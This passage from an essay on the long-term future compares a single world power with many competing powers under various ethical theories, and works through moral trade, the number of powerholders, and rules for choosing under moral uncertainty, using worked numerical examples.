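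But the table shows that prioritarians can prefer the crowded future even more strongly than total utilitarians do. Tarsney and Wilkinson's *Longtermism in an Infinite World* classes prioritarian and critical-level theories as additive, like total utilitarianism. On additive theories, enough small contributions can outweigh a few large ones. A prioritarian could avoid this result by adding a critical level.

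### Suffering, excellence and legitimacy

If suffering simply counts for more than happiness, then a 1 per cent chance that a singleton fills the universe with suffering is as bad as a competitive future that is certain to devote 1 per cent of its resources to suffering. A singleton could ban cruelty everywhere, which no power among many could do, and Buhler argues that competition may remove concern for suffering. Caplan, however, fears a totalitarian world state. People who give suffering more weight would favour a singleton unless they thought the risk of a cruel one outweighed the suffering that competition would allow.

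Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, on some suffering-focused views, settling many other stars might be a catastrophe however people shared them out. On those views, a singleton that refused to expand would be close to the best outcome, and a race between civilizations that burned up galaxies might do some good.

The comparison also changes if there is a limit to how good a future can be but no limit to how bad. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Assadi, describes a future in which the solar system supports a huge number of beings in excruciating pain. Making that future ten times larger seems to make it about ten times worse, whereas a utopia ten times larger doesn't seem ten times better. If a happy solar system is already close to the upper limit, and about 10²² star systems lie within reach, the worst future could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best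 is good. On such a view, even a minuscule chance of the worst future would outweigh everything else, and promoting human extinction might be one of the best things to do. MacAskill and Assadi treat this implication as a problem for the view.

Limiting how bad a world can be causes a different problem, which Forethought calls "cheap suffering" in its draft on the saturation view. Once enough suffering exists, adding more of the same kind makes almost no difference, so if a tyrant already had enough victims, another billion would hardly count. One barely good life could then justify an enormous amount of additional suffering.

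Perfectionists value the development of abilities and achievements such as knowledge and art. They would object strongly to a singleton that succeeded in filling the universe with what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no real autonomy or growth. A hedonist, who thinks only experiences matter, might call this future ideal, while someone who valued knowledge and friendship might think it had lost almost everything. In a world with many powers, somebody is more likely to pursue excellence, but selection would protect only the kinds of excellence that helped their holders compete.

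For perfectionists, the answer depends mainly on whether the best achievements matter or the total amount of achievement. If the aim is for someone to write the greatest poems, one well-protected region could achieve almost as much as the whole universe, and a multipolar future looks attractive. But if a million excellent poets are a million times as good as one, perfectionists have the same reason as total utilitarians to want a singleton that shares their aims.

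Pluralists may value variety and freedom as well as welfare, so their strongest objection is to a singleton locked into one way of life. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that people create value by working out, in their own lives, what is worth caring about, and that no planner can assemble this knowledge. If so, even a varied singleton that reproduced every known good life would leave out the value of discovering what to care about. This objection is weaker against a reflecting singleton, whose inhabitants could keep revising its aims. It also applies to a future where competition leaves nobody able to live in an untested way.

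Rights theorists and contractualists also care how a future came about. Contractualists hold, roughly, that an arrangement is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject the principles behind it. If two singletons were identical except that one was founded by a treaty everyone accepted and the other by a coup, a utilitarian would value them equally, while a rights theorist might accept the first and condemn the second. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* calls extreme concentration of power unfair and notes that many routes to it, such as coups, are illegitimate. *Public policy and superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) says long-term AI policy should weigh process as well as efficiency, allocation and population.

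These theories don't automatically favor competition, since the competing powers may have seized their territory by force or got there first. But they tend to count against a permanently locked singleton, because people born later can't agree to it in advance. They would favor a singleton that everyone had agreed to join and could still reform over a competitive future that began in conquest.

### How value rises with resources

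People who accept the same theory may disagree about how fast value rises with resources. A total utilitarian normally thinks that twice as many equally happy people are twice as good. A bounded total utilitarian adds up welfare in the same way but thinks the value of the total approaches a ceiling as the total grows.

Suppose we favour some set of values and compare two futures. In the first, a singleton has a 10 per cent chance of using all resources to promote those values, and otherwise uses none for them. In the second, a multipolar future, 10 per cent of resources are certain to go towards those values, but competition wastes a fifth of that share, leaving 8 per cent. The figure of a fifth is invented, since nobody has a reliable estimate of the waste. The table gives the expected value of each future if value equals the share of resources that promotes those values, the square root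 of that share, or its square.

| View | 10 per cent chance of everything | Certain 10 per cent share, a fifth wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (share) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Diminishing (square root of share) | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Fussy (square of share) | 0.10 | 0.006 |

On the linear view, the singleton is better only because of the waste. If a singleton had less than an 8 per cent chance of holding the favoured values, the multipolar future would be better. That could easily happen because, as Forethought notes, many of the ways power becomes concentrated select for bad rulers. On the diminishing view, the multipolar future is almost three times as good, and it would still be better if value levelled off more slowly than a square root. If value is the share raised to some power, any power below about 0.91 is enough. On the fussy view, the singleton is about 16 times as good.

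These scores assume that nothing anyone else does with resources has any value. Suppose instead that a unit of resources in other hands is worth v times as much as in the favoured hands, that competition wastes a fifth of everyone's resources, and that the square root applies to the combined total. The singleton then scores 0.1 + 0.9√v and the multipolar future scores √(0.08 + 0.72v). The two are equal when v is one ninth. When v is one half, the singleton scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66, because losing the gamble still leaves much of value, while competition wastes resources that others would also have put to valuable use.

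The linear result reverses if other people do enough harm, and the multipolar future becomes the better one. When v is −0.5, the multipolar future scores −0.28 and the singleton −0.35, because competition wastes some of the resources that would have caused harm.

The scores also assume that the favoured values keep their share. If competition halves that share every million years, it falls from 8 to 1 per cent after three million years. On the diminishing view, a 1 per cent share is worth 0.10, the same as the singleton gamble, and any further loss makes the singleton better. If most of the future's value comes later than that, someone who holds this view has to be fairly sure that strategy stealing or a defensive advantage would protect good values in order to prefer a multipolar future. On the linear view, the singleton is already better, and erosion increases the difference.

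A diminishing view can also be nearly linear in practice. Suppose the square root applies to the value of the whole universe, and alien civilizations already contribute as much value as we could create. Winning everything would then raise the total from √1 to √2, a gain of 0.414, so a 10 per cent chance of it is worth 0.041. The certain 8 per cent would raise the total from √1 to √1.08, a gain of 0.039. The singleton now scores higher, and more alien value would bring the ratio of the two scores closer to the linear ratio of 10 to 8. The advantage of the multipolar future therefore depends on counting only the value that our own civilization creates.

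### Why a view may be fussy

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view fussy if, by its standards, only a narrow range of futures come close to the best feasible one, and easygoing if many do. To classify a view, they assume that humanity survives but makes no more effort than today to bring about the best outcome. The view is fussy if it implies that humanity would then have less than about a 1 per cent chance of achieving half the best feasible value.

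By this test, even the linear view is fussy, because reaching half of the best total takes at least half of all accessible resources, used in nearly the best way. It would take 71 per cent of them on the squared view, but only 25 per cent on the square-root view. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it very implausible that value rises faster than resources, so probably few people hold the squared view as it stands.

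Fussiness can also arise because value depends on several things. If a good future needs happiness, freedom and diversity, we might multiply the scores for each instead of adding them. Suppose a singleton filled with happy clones scores 1 for happiness, 0.9 for freedom and 0.1 for diversity, while a multipolar future scores 0.5 for each. The singleton scores higher if we add (2 versus 1.5) but lower if we multiply (0.09 versus 0.125).

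In a toy version with five independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average product is about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand futures scores about 0.48. About 1.5 per cent of futures reach half that score. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth only about 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one. But the factors may not be independent. If all five, such as freedom, knowledge and happiness, rose and fell together perfectly, the average product would be one sixth, more than five times as high.

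A small amount of suffering can greatly reduce a future's value even on some views with a ceiling on value, though such views may look more forgiving. Suppose a view adds up good and bad separately, with a ceiling on the good and an equally strict floor on the bad, and one solar system of happy lives is more than halfway to the ceiling. One solar system of suffering would then be more than halfway to the floor. If a civilization filled 10²² star systems with happy lives and just one with suffering, the bad would cancel more than half of the most the good could be worth, leaving the future with less than half of the best possible value. Such a view would favour a singleton able to prevent all suffering, because a future with many independent powers would almost certainly contain some.

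Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling makes the view easygoing, but it has a strange implication. A future with a million galaxies of happiness and a million galaxies of equally intense suffering would have zero value, yet adding one happy solar system would raise it to more than half of the best possible value.

A future can score low on a fussy view without being bleak. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* makes this point about a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best. Our own world, with all the harm and pain removed, might score that low.

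### Futures between perfect and worthless

*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the view that a future must be either nearly perfect or nearly worthless, and considers three arguments for it. The paper calls this view Dichotomy and traces it to Bostrom. Fussy views can make Dichotomy seem true. If it were true, the only question would be whether a singleton or competition had the better chance of reaching a nearly perfect future.

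MacAskill and Assadi dispute the argument that any decent civilization would eventually reach an almost ideal state. They give the example of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it to keep his present aims. People who became rich enough might satisfy their selfish wants and spend the rest on doing good, but they could have mistaken moral aims, such as filling the universe with temples to their favourite god.

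Another argument is that the maximum possible value is so low that most surviving civilizations would get close to it. This argument fails if badness is not as tightly limited, because futures could then range from good to terrible.

The remaining argument is that the best use of resources is so much better than any other likely use that the others are close to worthless. The evidence about human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations of light and sound grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and there is some sign that pleasure does too. Moorhouse and MacAskill had thought a very uneven distribution of value likely, while the later paper recommends remaining agnostic.

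If different groups control different shares of the universe, the future may have intermediate value even if the best use of resources is a thousand times better than the rest. Suppose ten groups each hold a tenth, and three of them use it in the best way. On a linear view, the future achieves about 30 per cent of the best possible value, before counting waste or any bargains between the groups. With other shares, it could achieve anything from almost nothing to almost everything. A singleton could also produce intermediate value if its ruler split resources between moral and selfish aims. But intermediate values are much more likely if power is divided and stays divided. If one group eventually conquered or absorbed the others, the result would again depend on that group's aims.

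Considering intermediate values can reverse a choice based only on avoiding catastrophe. In an example from the paper, a strong world government would eliminate a 1 per cent risk of extinction by terrorists this century, but would permanently make civilization 5 per cent less valuable by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If survival without the government has a value of 1, the future's expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. The government would be worthwhile only if it reduced the future's value by less than 1 per cent.

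However, the example includes only one century of risk. If the same risk recurred every century, the chance of surviving six centuries without the government would be about 94 per cent, and the government would be the better choice. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, also objects that the paper argues against an especially strong form of Bostrom's position. The commenter roughly accepts Dichotomy but thinks other rules of thumb may sometimes work better than always minimising existential risk.

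### Verdicts and deciding facts

The table lists the future that each theory tends to favour and the fact most likely to change the verdict.

| Theory | Future it tends to favour | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | A singleton that aims at wellbeing and expands | How likely the singleton is to have good aims, and whether crowded lives under competition are worth living |
| Average utilitarianism | A singleton that limits copying and keeps quality of life high | How well everyone outside our control has lived |
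| Priority to the worse off | A singleton that guarantees a decent minimum | Whether it protects its worst-off members, and whether numbers can outweigh quality |
| Extra weight for suffering | A singleton that prevents suffering, perhaps by not expanding | Whether the chance of a cruel singleton outweighs the suffering that competition would allow |
| Perfectionism | Many powers if the heights matter; a singleton with the right aims if the total matters | Whether selection would spare excellence that has no competitive use |
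| Pluralism about variety | Many powers with different ways of life | Whether competition would make them alike, and whether a singleton would aim at variety |
| Pluralism about freedom | A reflecting singleton that its people control, or many self-governing powers | Whether people can restrain their rulers and escape competitive pressure |
| Rights-based and contractualist theories | Whichever future came about legitimately, but rarely a locked singleton | Whether people agreed to it and can still change it |

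## Trade between value systems and the number of powers

People with different ethical theories may not need to settle which one should govern the future. If they want different things from different resources, they can bargain, and each side might get nearly everything it wants. How much they could gain depends partly on the number of powerholders, meaning people or groups with a real say in how resources are used. A world republic could have billions of powerholders, while a multipolar future of ten tyrannies might have only ten.

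### Bargains between people who disagree

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, while Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if Paul gives up meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something that matters more to them.

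Even direct opponents can trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. If the campaigns are equally effective, the donations cancel out, so both would do better to give the money to Oxfam, a charity they both support. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective. Each would then see the two donations as a net gain of $500 for their own campaign, and would do better to send the $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign.

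People will accept a trade only if it leaves them better off than no deal, and sometimes no simple swap does that for both sides. Two people might achieve far more by working together, but each might still prefer working alone on their own project to joining the other's. Ord suggests that they could toss a coin to choose a project, or that the person whose project they choose could donate to a cause the other prefers.

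The main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to know that Paul has given up meat, and also that he wouldn't have done it anyway. Contracts and inspections can help with the first problem but not the second. Moral trade can also reward bad behaviour, since someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might take it up in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord thinks the gains could be large, but he doubts that they could match those of ordinary trade.

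### Dividing the galaxies

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade in the far future. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, for which the Milky Way has ample room, while a small minority are total utilitarians who want as many galaxies as they can get. If the majority take the Milky Way and the minority take all the other reachable galaxies, the majority get almost everything they want, and the minority give up only one galaxy out of about 20 billion.

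The minority don't need to start with most of the resources. A multi-millionaire who loves Roman coins bearing Julius Caesar's portrait could buy most of them, despite owning a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most collectors would rather have the money. The minority might be able to trade a little for many distant galaxies for the same reason, since most other groups might rather have something else. Groups could also trade because some want their resources sooner, or because some are more willing to gamble on galaxies that aliens may already have settled.

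The same resources can sometimes satisfy two groups with different values. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Forethought calls this a hybrid good.

The essay predicts that superintelligent AI will find good deals and make unbreakable contracts, which would solve the first of Ord's problems. The second might remain, because a group with no use for distant galaxies could pretend to want them and then demand a lot in return for giving them up.

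MacAskill used to think that, if humanity survived, the expected value of the future was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. After working through the essay's arguments about moral agreement and trade, he raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent.

### Rivals for the same resources

Trade achieves much less between groups with linear views, on which value rises in proportion to resources, if each wants to use every galaxy in its own way. Neither has anything it can give up without much loss. According to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), even a hybrid good that served two such groups almost perfectly could only double what they get. If each owns one galaxy, each gets one galaxy's worth of value alone, and at most two if both galaxies serve both groups. To gain a hundredfold, they would need 98 more partners and a single use of resources that was nearly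 ideal by 100 different standards.

Similar values can make trade harder. Suppose Annie and Bob both care most about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares most about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship can honour both gods.

Few people today have plans for distant galaxies, but that could change as they become richer. Someone who already had every comfort might want endless copies of themselves, or more and more shrines in their own honour. The timing of a bargain could therefore matter a great deal, because people who would settle for a modest share now might want as many galaxies as they could get once they were very rich.

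Decision rules matter too. If everything goes to a majority vote, the majority may ban something that it cares little about but a minority values highly. A democratic singleton could prevent many good trades this way.

### Threats

Bargaining also gives people a way to exploit one another. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. She could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. If people with good values are less willing to make threats, they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

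Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* uses a simple calculation to show how much harm threats could do. Suppose people use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats and the rest to do good. If good and bad count equally, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01, or 98 per cent of the best possible. If bad counts 100 times as much, the future is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing.

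The table gives Forethought's judgement of whether trade would lead to a mostly great future on different views of value.

| View of value | If people carry out some threats | If nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on value; bad subtracted from good first, with equal weight | Likely | Likely |
| The same, but bad counts for much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Ceiling on the good; bad counted separately | Unlikely, and the total could be zero or negative | Likely |
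| No ceiling; good and bad have equal weight | Uncertain, and unlikely if other groups' aims are incompatible | The same |
| No ceiling; bad counts for much more | Unlikely | Unlikely if other groups' aims are incompatible |

Laws against blackmail exist, but no legal system rules out every threat of this kind. Forethought suspects that it would be hard to define which threats to ban. A singleton with one ruler would have no outside rival to threaten it. People who give suffering great weight might therefore prefer fewer powers, even if that meant giving up some gains from trade.

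### How many powerholders are enough

In April 2026, Forethought posted a model on the EA Forum that relates the value of the future to the number of powerholders. It assumes that one moral view is right and that this view is linear. A few powerholders, called bodhisattvas, hold the right view and want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings. Others are rivals, who want the same galaxies for an incompatible purpose, such as leaving them untouched. The rest are easygoers, who care about the Milky Way but not much about anything farther away.

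Suppose an auction decides who gets which part of space. The easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies, and the bodhisattvas and rivals split the distant ones. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal wealth, the future achieves B/(R + B) of its possible value, or almost none if there are no bodhisattvas.

Let p be the chance that a given powerholder is a bodhisattva and q the chance that they are a rival. Someone who is one or the other is a bodhisattva with probability p/(p + q), so that is also the share bodhisattvas get on average whenever anybody wants the distant galaxies. With N powerholders, the expected value is therefore

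p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N],

where the part in square brackets is the chance that there is at least one bodhisattva or rival.

If p and q are both 1 in 10,000, a future with one powerholder has an expected value of 0.01 per cent of the best possible value. This rises to 9 per cent with 1,000 powerholders and 43 per cent with 10,000, but never exceeds 50 per cent.

The number of powerholders matters here only because they can trade. If they all kept equal shares and used them for their own purposes, the bodhisattvas' expected share would be 0.01 per cent whether there were one powerholder or a billion. Trade can multiply that share by up to 5,000 because the easygoers give up galaxies they don't want.

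Nobody knows the values of p and q. Forethought guesses that 0.1 to 50 per cent of people are committed enough to doing good, that 10 to 50 per cent of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1 to 100 per cent of those who would do so start from the right intuitions. Multiplying these figures gives a range from 1 person in a million to 1 in 4. If rivals are roughly as rare as bodhisattvas, adding powerholders keeps helping until there are between 100,000 and a million of them.

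The result is very different if rivals are common. *Convergence and Compromise* offers a rough guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with linear views as in the whole population. If that ratio also held for bodhisattvas, and 1 person in 10,000 were a bodhisattva, the ceiling on their share of the distant galaxies would fall from 50 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Ten powerholders would be enough to reach about two thirds of that ceiling. The model's case for many thousands of powerholders therefore depends on most of them having little interest in distant galaxies.

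### Goods that everyone values a little

Another kind of trade might help if nearly everyone did want those galaxies. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, but that none of them values enough to provide alone. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy and value copies of themselves 1,000 times as much as happy civilizations. Acting alone, each would fill their galaxy with copies. If they all agreed to create happy civilizations instead, each would get a million galaxies of happy civilizations rather than one galaxy of copies, an outcome 1,000 times better by their own standards.

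If a shared good is worth m times as much to each person as their private projects, N people gain from such a deal when N × m is more than 1. Forethought guesses that m is between one millionth and 1, so adding powerholders could help until there were about a million.

In another of its examples, people have $100 trillion to spend altogether. They care a lot about basic comforts up to a point, and they value private projects 5 billion times as much as a shared good.

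| Who decides | Basic comforts | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

Funding a shared good together is difficult because each person would prefer everyone else to pay. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs will fail if one person refuses. If 90 per cent of signatures are enough, each person has a reason to let the others sign. People who expected such a deal might edit their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought therefore thinks taxation is the most promising method, and it warns against a future with millions of independent powers and no way to make any of them pay. It favours one government,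 or a small number of them, with power spread widely among the people who decide how to spend the taxes.

Spreading power doesn't always help, though. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, regardless of how much good each dollar does. If that continued, neither coordination nor a wider spread of power would change how much they gave. A sole ruler might even give more. Suppose 1,000 people have two units of resources each, and each wants to keep one before giving any away. Together they would spend 1,000 units on the shared good, while a single ruler with the same wants and all 2,000 units would keep one and spend 1,999.

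People might also agree on the wrong things, such as punishing wrongdoers far too harshly, or leave some people out of their agreements. Someone who values their nation's good 100 times as much as the good of all would gain more from a deal with a billion compatriots than from one with all 10 billion people.

If one argument is right, even a sole ruler has a reason to devote resources to shared goods. The universe, or a larger multiverse, may contain vast numbers of beings who make decisions in much the same way as the ruler. If the ruler chooses something they all value, that is evidence that the others will choose it too, even though they can never communicate with the ruler. Forethought thinks the gains could be enormous, but the argument will persuade only rulers who think this kind of evidence should affect their choices.

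### Arguments among equals, and people who could destroy everything

Having several powerholders could also improve their values. A dictator may be surrounded by flatterers who depend on him for everything, while powerholders who meet as equals are freer to disagree. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from having 10 to 100 powerholders instead of one, provided they talk to one another.

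Having more powerholders makes it more likely that one of them will develop an unusual view with an insight the others have missed. But it may be enough for one powerholder to have AI systems investigate every known set of values and invent millions more. Forethought guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 powerholders would do this, so by this reasoning there is little to gain from having more than about 10,000.

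Having more powerholders also raises the chance that one of them will be a destroyer, who might start a ruinous race for space or trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy everything it reached. Forethought doubts that anyone could do so much damage alone, because the others could demand safeguards before letting anyone leave the solar system. If someone could, having too many powerholders would lower the future's expected value. Suppose p and q are still 1 in 10,000, and a single destroyer reduces the future's value to zero. If 1 powerholder in a million is a destroyer, the expected value peaks at 48 per cent with about 27,000 powerholders and falls to 18 per cent with a million. If 1 in 10,000 is a destroyer, it peaks at 19 per cent with about 5,500 and is close to zero with 100,000.

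Taking these effects together, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is roughly 10,000 to a million. It stresses that this range is very sensitive to guesses about hard-to-estimate quantities. It thinks the best number is probably higher once other objections to concentrated power, such as its unfairness, are included.

The range also assumes that powerholders differ from one another as much as people picked at random from everyone alive today. A group that seized power together would probably be much more alike. Suppose 1,000 powerholders belonged to ten factions of 100, with identical values within each faction. In the model without destroyers, the expected value would then be the same as for ten individuals, 0.1 per cent instead of 9 per cent.

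### Who could keep the bargains

A locked singleton with one ruler would have nobody to trade with, so its value would depend almost entirely on that ruler's aims. Unrestrained competition would leave many possible trading partners but no reliable way to enforce their agreements, and some, like Carlsmith's locusts, would have no interest in trading. The auction in Forethought's model also needs someone to enforce claims to galaxies that nobody has reached yet. If Hanson is right that property rights would be hard to enforce against fast-moving colonists, others might take those galaxies before the buyers arrived.

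A singleton run by a million people with different values could have as much moral trade as a million independent states, and it could collect taxes for shared goods more easily. It might also lock in a bargain they had all accepted, but people born later would have had no part in making that bargain.

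## Choosing under moral uncertainty

A person might know exactly what two futures would contain and still not know which to choose, because she is unsure how much freedom, suffering or the number of lives should count. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. She can't resolve it by trading, as people who hold different ethical theories can with each other, but philosophers have proposed several rules for how she could decide.

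### Weighing theories by credence

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend a rule they call maximizing expected choiceworthiness. As in an expected value calculation, you weight each moral theory's score for an option by your credence in that theory (how probable you think it is) and add up the results. You then choose the option with the highest total.

Suppose someone compares a fairly kind, locked-in singleton with a competitive future. She has a credence of 0.5 in total utilitarianism, 0.3 in a pluralist view that values variety and freedom, and 0.2 in a view that gives extra weight to suffering. These numbers are invented.

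| Theory | Credence | Locked future | Competitive future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 0.5 | 60 | 40 |
| Pluralism | 0.3 | 20 | 70 |
| Extra weight for suffering | 0.2 | −10 | −60 |
| **Expected score** | | **34** | **29** |

The locked future scores 5 points higher. Total utilitarianism adds 10 points to its lead (half of the 20-point gap), the suffering view adds another 10, and pluralism subtracts 15.

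The main argument for this rule is that we already deal with uncertainty about facts in the same way. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is sure she shouldn't eat a person but unsure whether a chicken counts as one. She can't tell whether her uncertainty is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which kind it was before she could decide what to order.

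Critics object that the rule is open to fanaticism, where a theory with enormous stakes can decide the choice even if you hardly believe it. For example, the view that there is a limit to how good a future can be, but none to how bad, could outweigh everything in the table even if your credence in it is one in a billion. MacAskill and colleagues reply that tiny chances of enormous value cause the same problem when you are unsure only about facts, so it isn't specific to moral uncertainty.

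### Following one theory, or holding a parliament

A simpler rule is to follow whichever theory you think most likely. In the example, that is total utilitarianism, so she should again choose the locked future. But suppose she realises that she has been combining two versions of utilitarianism, one about pleasure and one about satisfied preferences, and gives each a credence of 0.25. Pluralism is now the theory she thinks most likely, so under this rule she should choose the competitive future, even though she is still 70 per cent confident that the locked future is better.

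She could avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be right, which is the locked future, at 70 per cent. But this rule doesn't account for how much is at stake. She would still choose the locked future if pluralists considered it a catastrophe and everyone else thought it only slightly better than competition.

Gustafsson, who once defended following the favourite theory, rejects that approach in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) because of what happens when people expect to learn more. Suppose you are evenly split between two theories and are about to receive news that will raise your credence in one of them to 60 per cent. You will then choose between a compromise worth 4 on both theories and an option worth 5 on your new favourite but 1 on the other. If you follow your favourite, you will reject the compromise.

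Suppose the first theory is right. The news has a 60 per cent chance of favouring it, so your plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always taking the compromise would give 4. The figures are the same if the second theory is right. The rule therefore leads you to a plan that is worse than always compromising, according to both theories. Gustafsson argues that the problem extends to other rules that avoid comparing the theories' scales.

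The idea of a moral parliament, which Bostrom first suggested, allows compromise between moral theories. Newberry and Ord (2021) develop it in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. You imagine that each theory sends delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions to a small minority. But you actually choose the option with the most votes, so you never act on one that hardly any delegates supported.

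In the example, 50 delegates would be utilitarians, 30 would be pluralists and 20 would hold the suffering view. Without a deal, the locked future would have a 70 per cent chance of winning, and the expected scores would be 54 for the utilitarians, 35 for the pluralists and −25 for the suffering view. All three groups would prefer a compromise future with scores of 55, 36 and −24 to this lottery, although the utilitarians might hold out for more. Weighted by credence, however, the compromise scores only 33.5, so someone maximizing expected choiceworthiness would still choose the locked future, which scores 34.

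The parliament avoids fanaticism because a theory's influence depends on your credence in it and not on the size of its scores. But its votes can form a cycle. Suppose three theories have equal numbers of delegates and rank three futures as follows.

| | First theory | Second theory | Third theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Locked singleton | Reflecting singleton | Competitive future |
| Middle | Reflecting singleton | Competitive future | Locked singleton |
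| Worst | Competitive future | Locked singleton | Reflecting singleton |

Two thirds of the delegates prefer the locked singleton to the reflecting one, two thirds prefer the reflecting singleton to competition, and two thirds prefer competition to the locked singleton, so the result could depend on which pair they vote on first. Newberry and Ord also admit that a parliament that decides one issue at a time can make a series of choices that every theory ranks below another series. It could avoid this by making every decision in one session, but that would be far too complicated to work out.

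Many philanthropists give to more than one charity. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, discusses splitting donations among charities in proportion to one's credence in the moral theories that recommend them. A civilization could divide its galaxies among different uses in this way, but it couldn't be partly a singleton and partly multipolar.

### Putting theories on one scale

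Expected choiceworthiness depends on how the theories' scales compare. If we divide the suffering view's scores by ten, to −1 and −6, the ranking reverses, with the locked future scoring 35.8 and the competitive future 39.8. Halving the original scores would produce a tie.

The smaller numbers describe the suffering view just as well. If a theory implies that one gap between futures is five times as large as another, multiplying all its scores by the same positive number keeps that ratio the same, just as a road that is twice as long as another in miles is also twice as long in kilometres.

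A tenfold difference could easily arise here. Suppose a total utilitarian gives happiness and suffering equal weight, while someone with the suffering view gives suffering ten times as much weight as happiness. If we assume they agree about how much happiness matters, suffering matters ten times as much on the suffering view as on the utilitarian one. If we assume instead that they agree about suffering, happiness matters only a tenth as much on the suffering view. The suffering view's scores are therefore ten times larger on the first assumption than on the second.

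MacAskill and colleagues find the same difficulty in comparing utilitarianism with giving priority to the worse off. Suppose that each year of life adds one unit of welfare, and that a prioritarian values a person's lifetime welfare at its square root. Giving nine more years to a 16-year-old is worth 9 to a utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, a ratio of 9 to 1. For a 64-year-old, the prioritarian value is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so the ratio is about 17 to 1. No single exchange rate between the theories makes them agree on the value of the extra years for both people, and neither theory gives a reason to set the rate by one person rather than the other.

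A decision-maker could respond by dividing her credence between the possible comparisons. If she thinks the larger and smaller scores for the suffering view are equally likely, the locked future wins by only 34.9 to 34.4.

Another approach is to rescale the theories so that those with equal credence have equal influence. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. When theories have no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. With only two futures, both rules make the gap between them the same size on every theory, so both rank the locked future higher because she has 70 per cent credence in theories that do.

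But adding a third future can change the result. Suppose a brutal tyranny is also possible, and that it scores −100 for a total utilitarian, −100 for a pluralist and −1,000 on the suffering view. Lockhart's rule, which gives each theory's best future 1 and its worst 0, now scores the locked future 0.912 and the competitive future 0.927. Competition wins because of an option nobody would choose. The tyranny is so bad on the suffering view that the gap between the other two futures becomes very small once that view's scores are rescaled. Equalising the variance reverses the result too. We could avoid this by applying either rule to all possible options at once, but for variance we would then have to decide how much weight to give each one.

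MacAskill and colleagues don't think these rules show how theories compare. They imagine two utilitarians. One counts only humans, and the other also counts animals, each at half the value of a human. A world with 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 to the first and 500 to the second. It seems obvious that they agree about the value of the humans. But if we made the two totals equal, as Lockhart's rule would, the 100 humans would be worth only 20 on the second view. This would imply that anyone who starts caring about animals has to care less about people.

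By the same reasoning, someone who came to the suffering view by adding concern for suffering to her utilitarianism has reason to keep the original scores, which put the locked future ahead, while someone who came to it by doubting the value of happiness has reason to use the smaller scores.

### Whether to wait

People could delay the choice until they know more. Suppose present values have a 0.6 chance of being right, later values would have a 0.9 chance, and the outcome is worth 1 if the right values are locked in and 0 otherwise. Locking in present values has an expected value of 0.6. If *r* is the risk that competition destroys the chance to choose in the meantime, waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × (1 − *r*), which is more than 0.6 only if *r* is below one third.

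More generally, if present values are right with probability *p* and later ones with probability *q*, waiting is better if the risk is below 1 − *p*/*q*.

| Chance present values are right | Chance later values are right | Waiting is better if the risk is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.99 | Below 1 per cent |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | Below 33 per cent |
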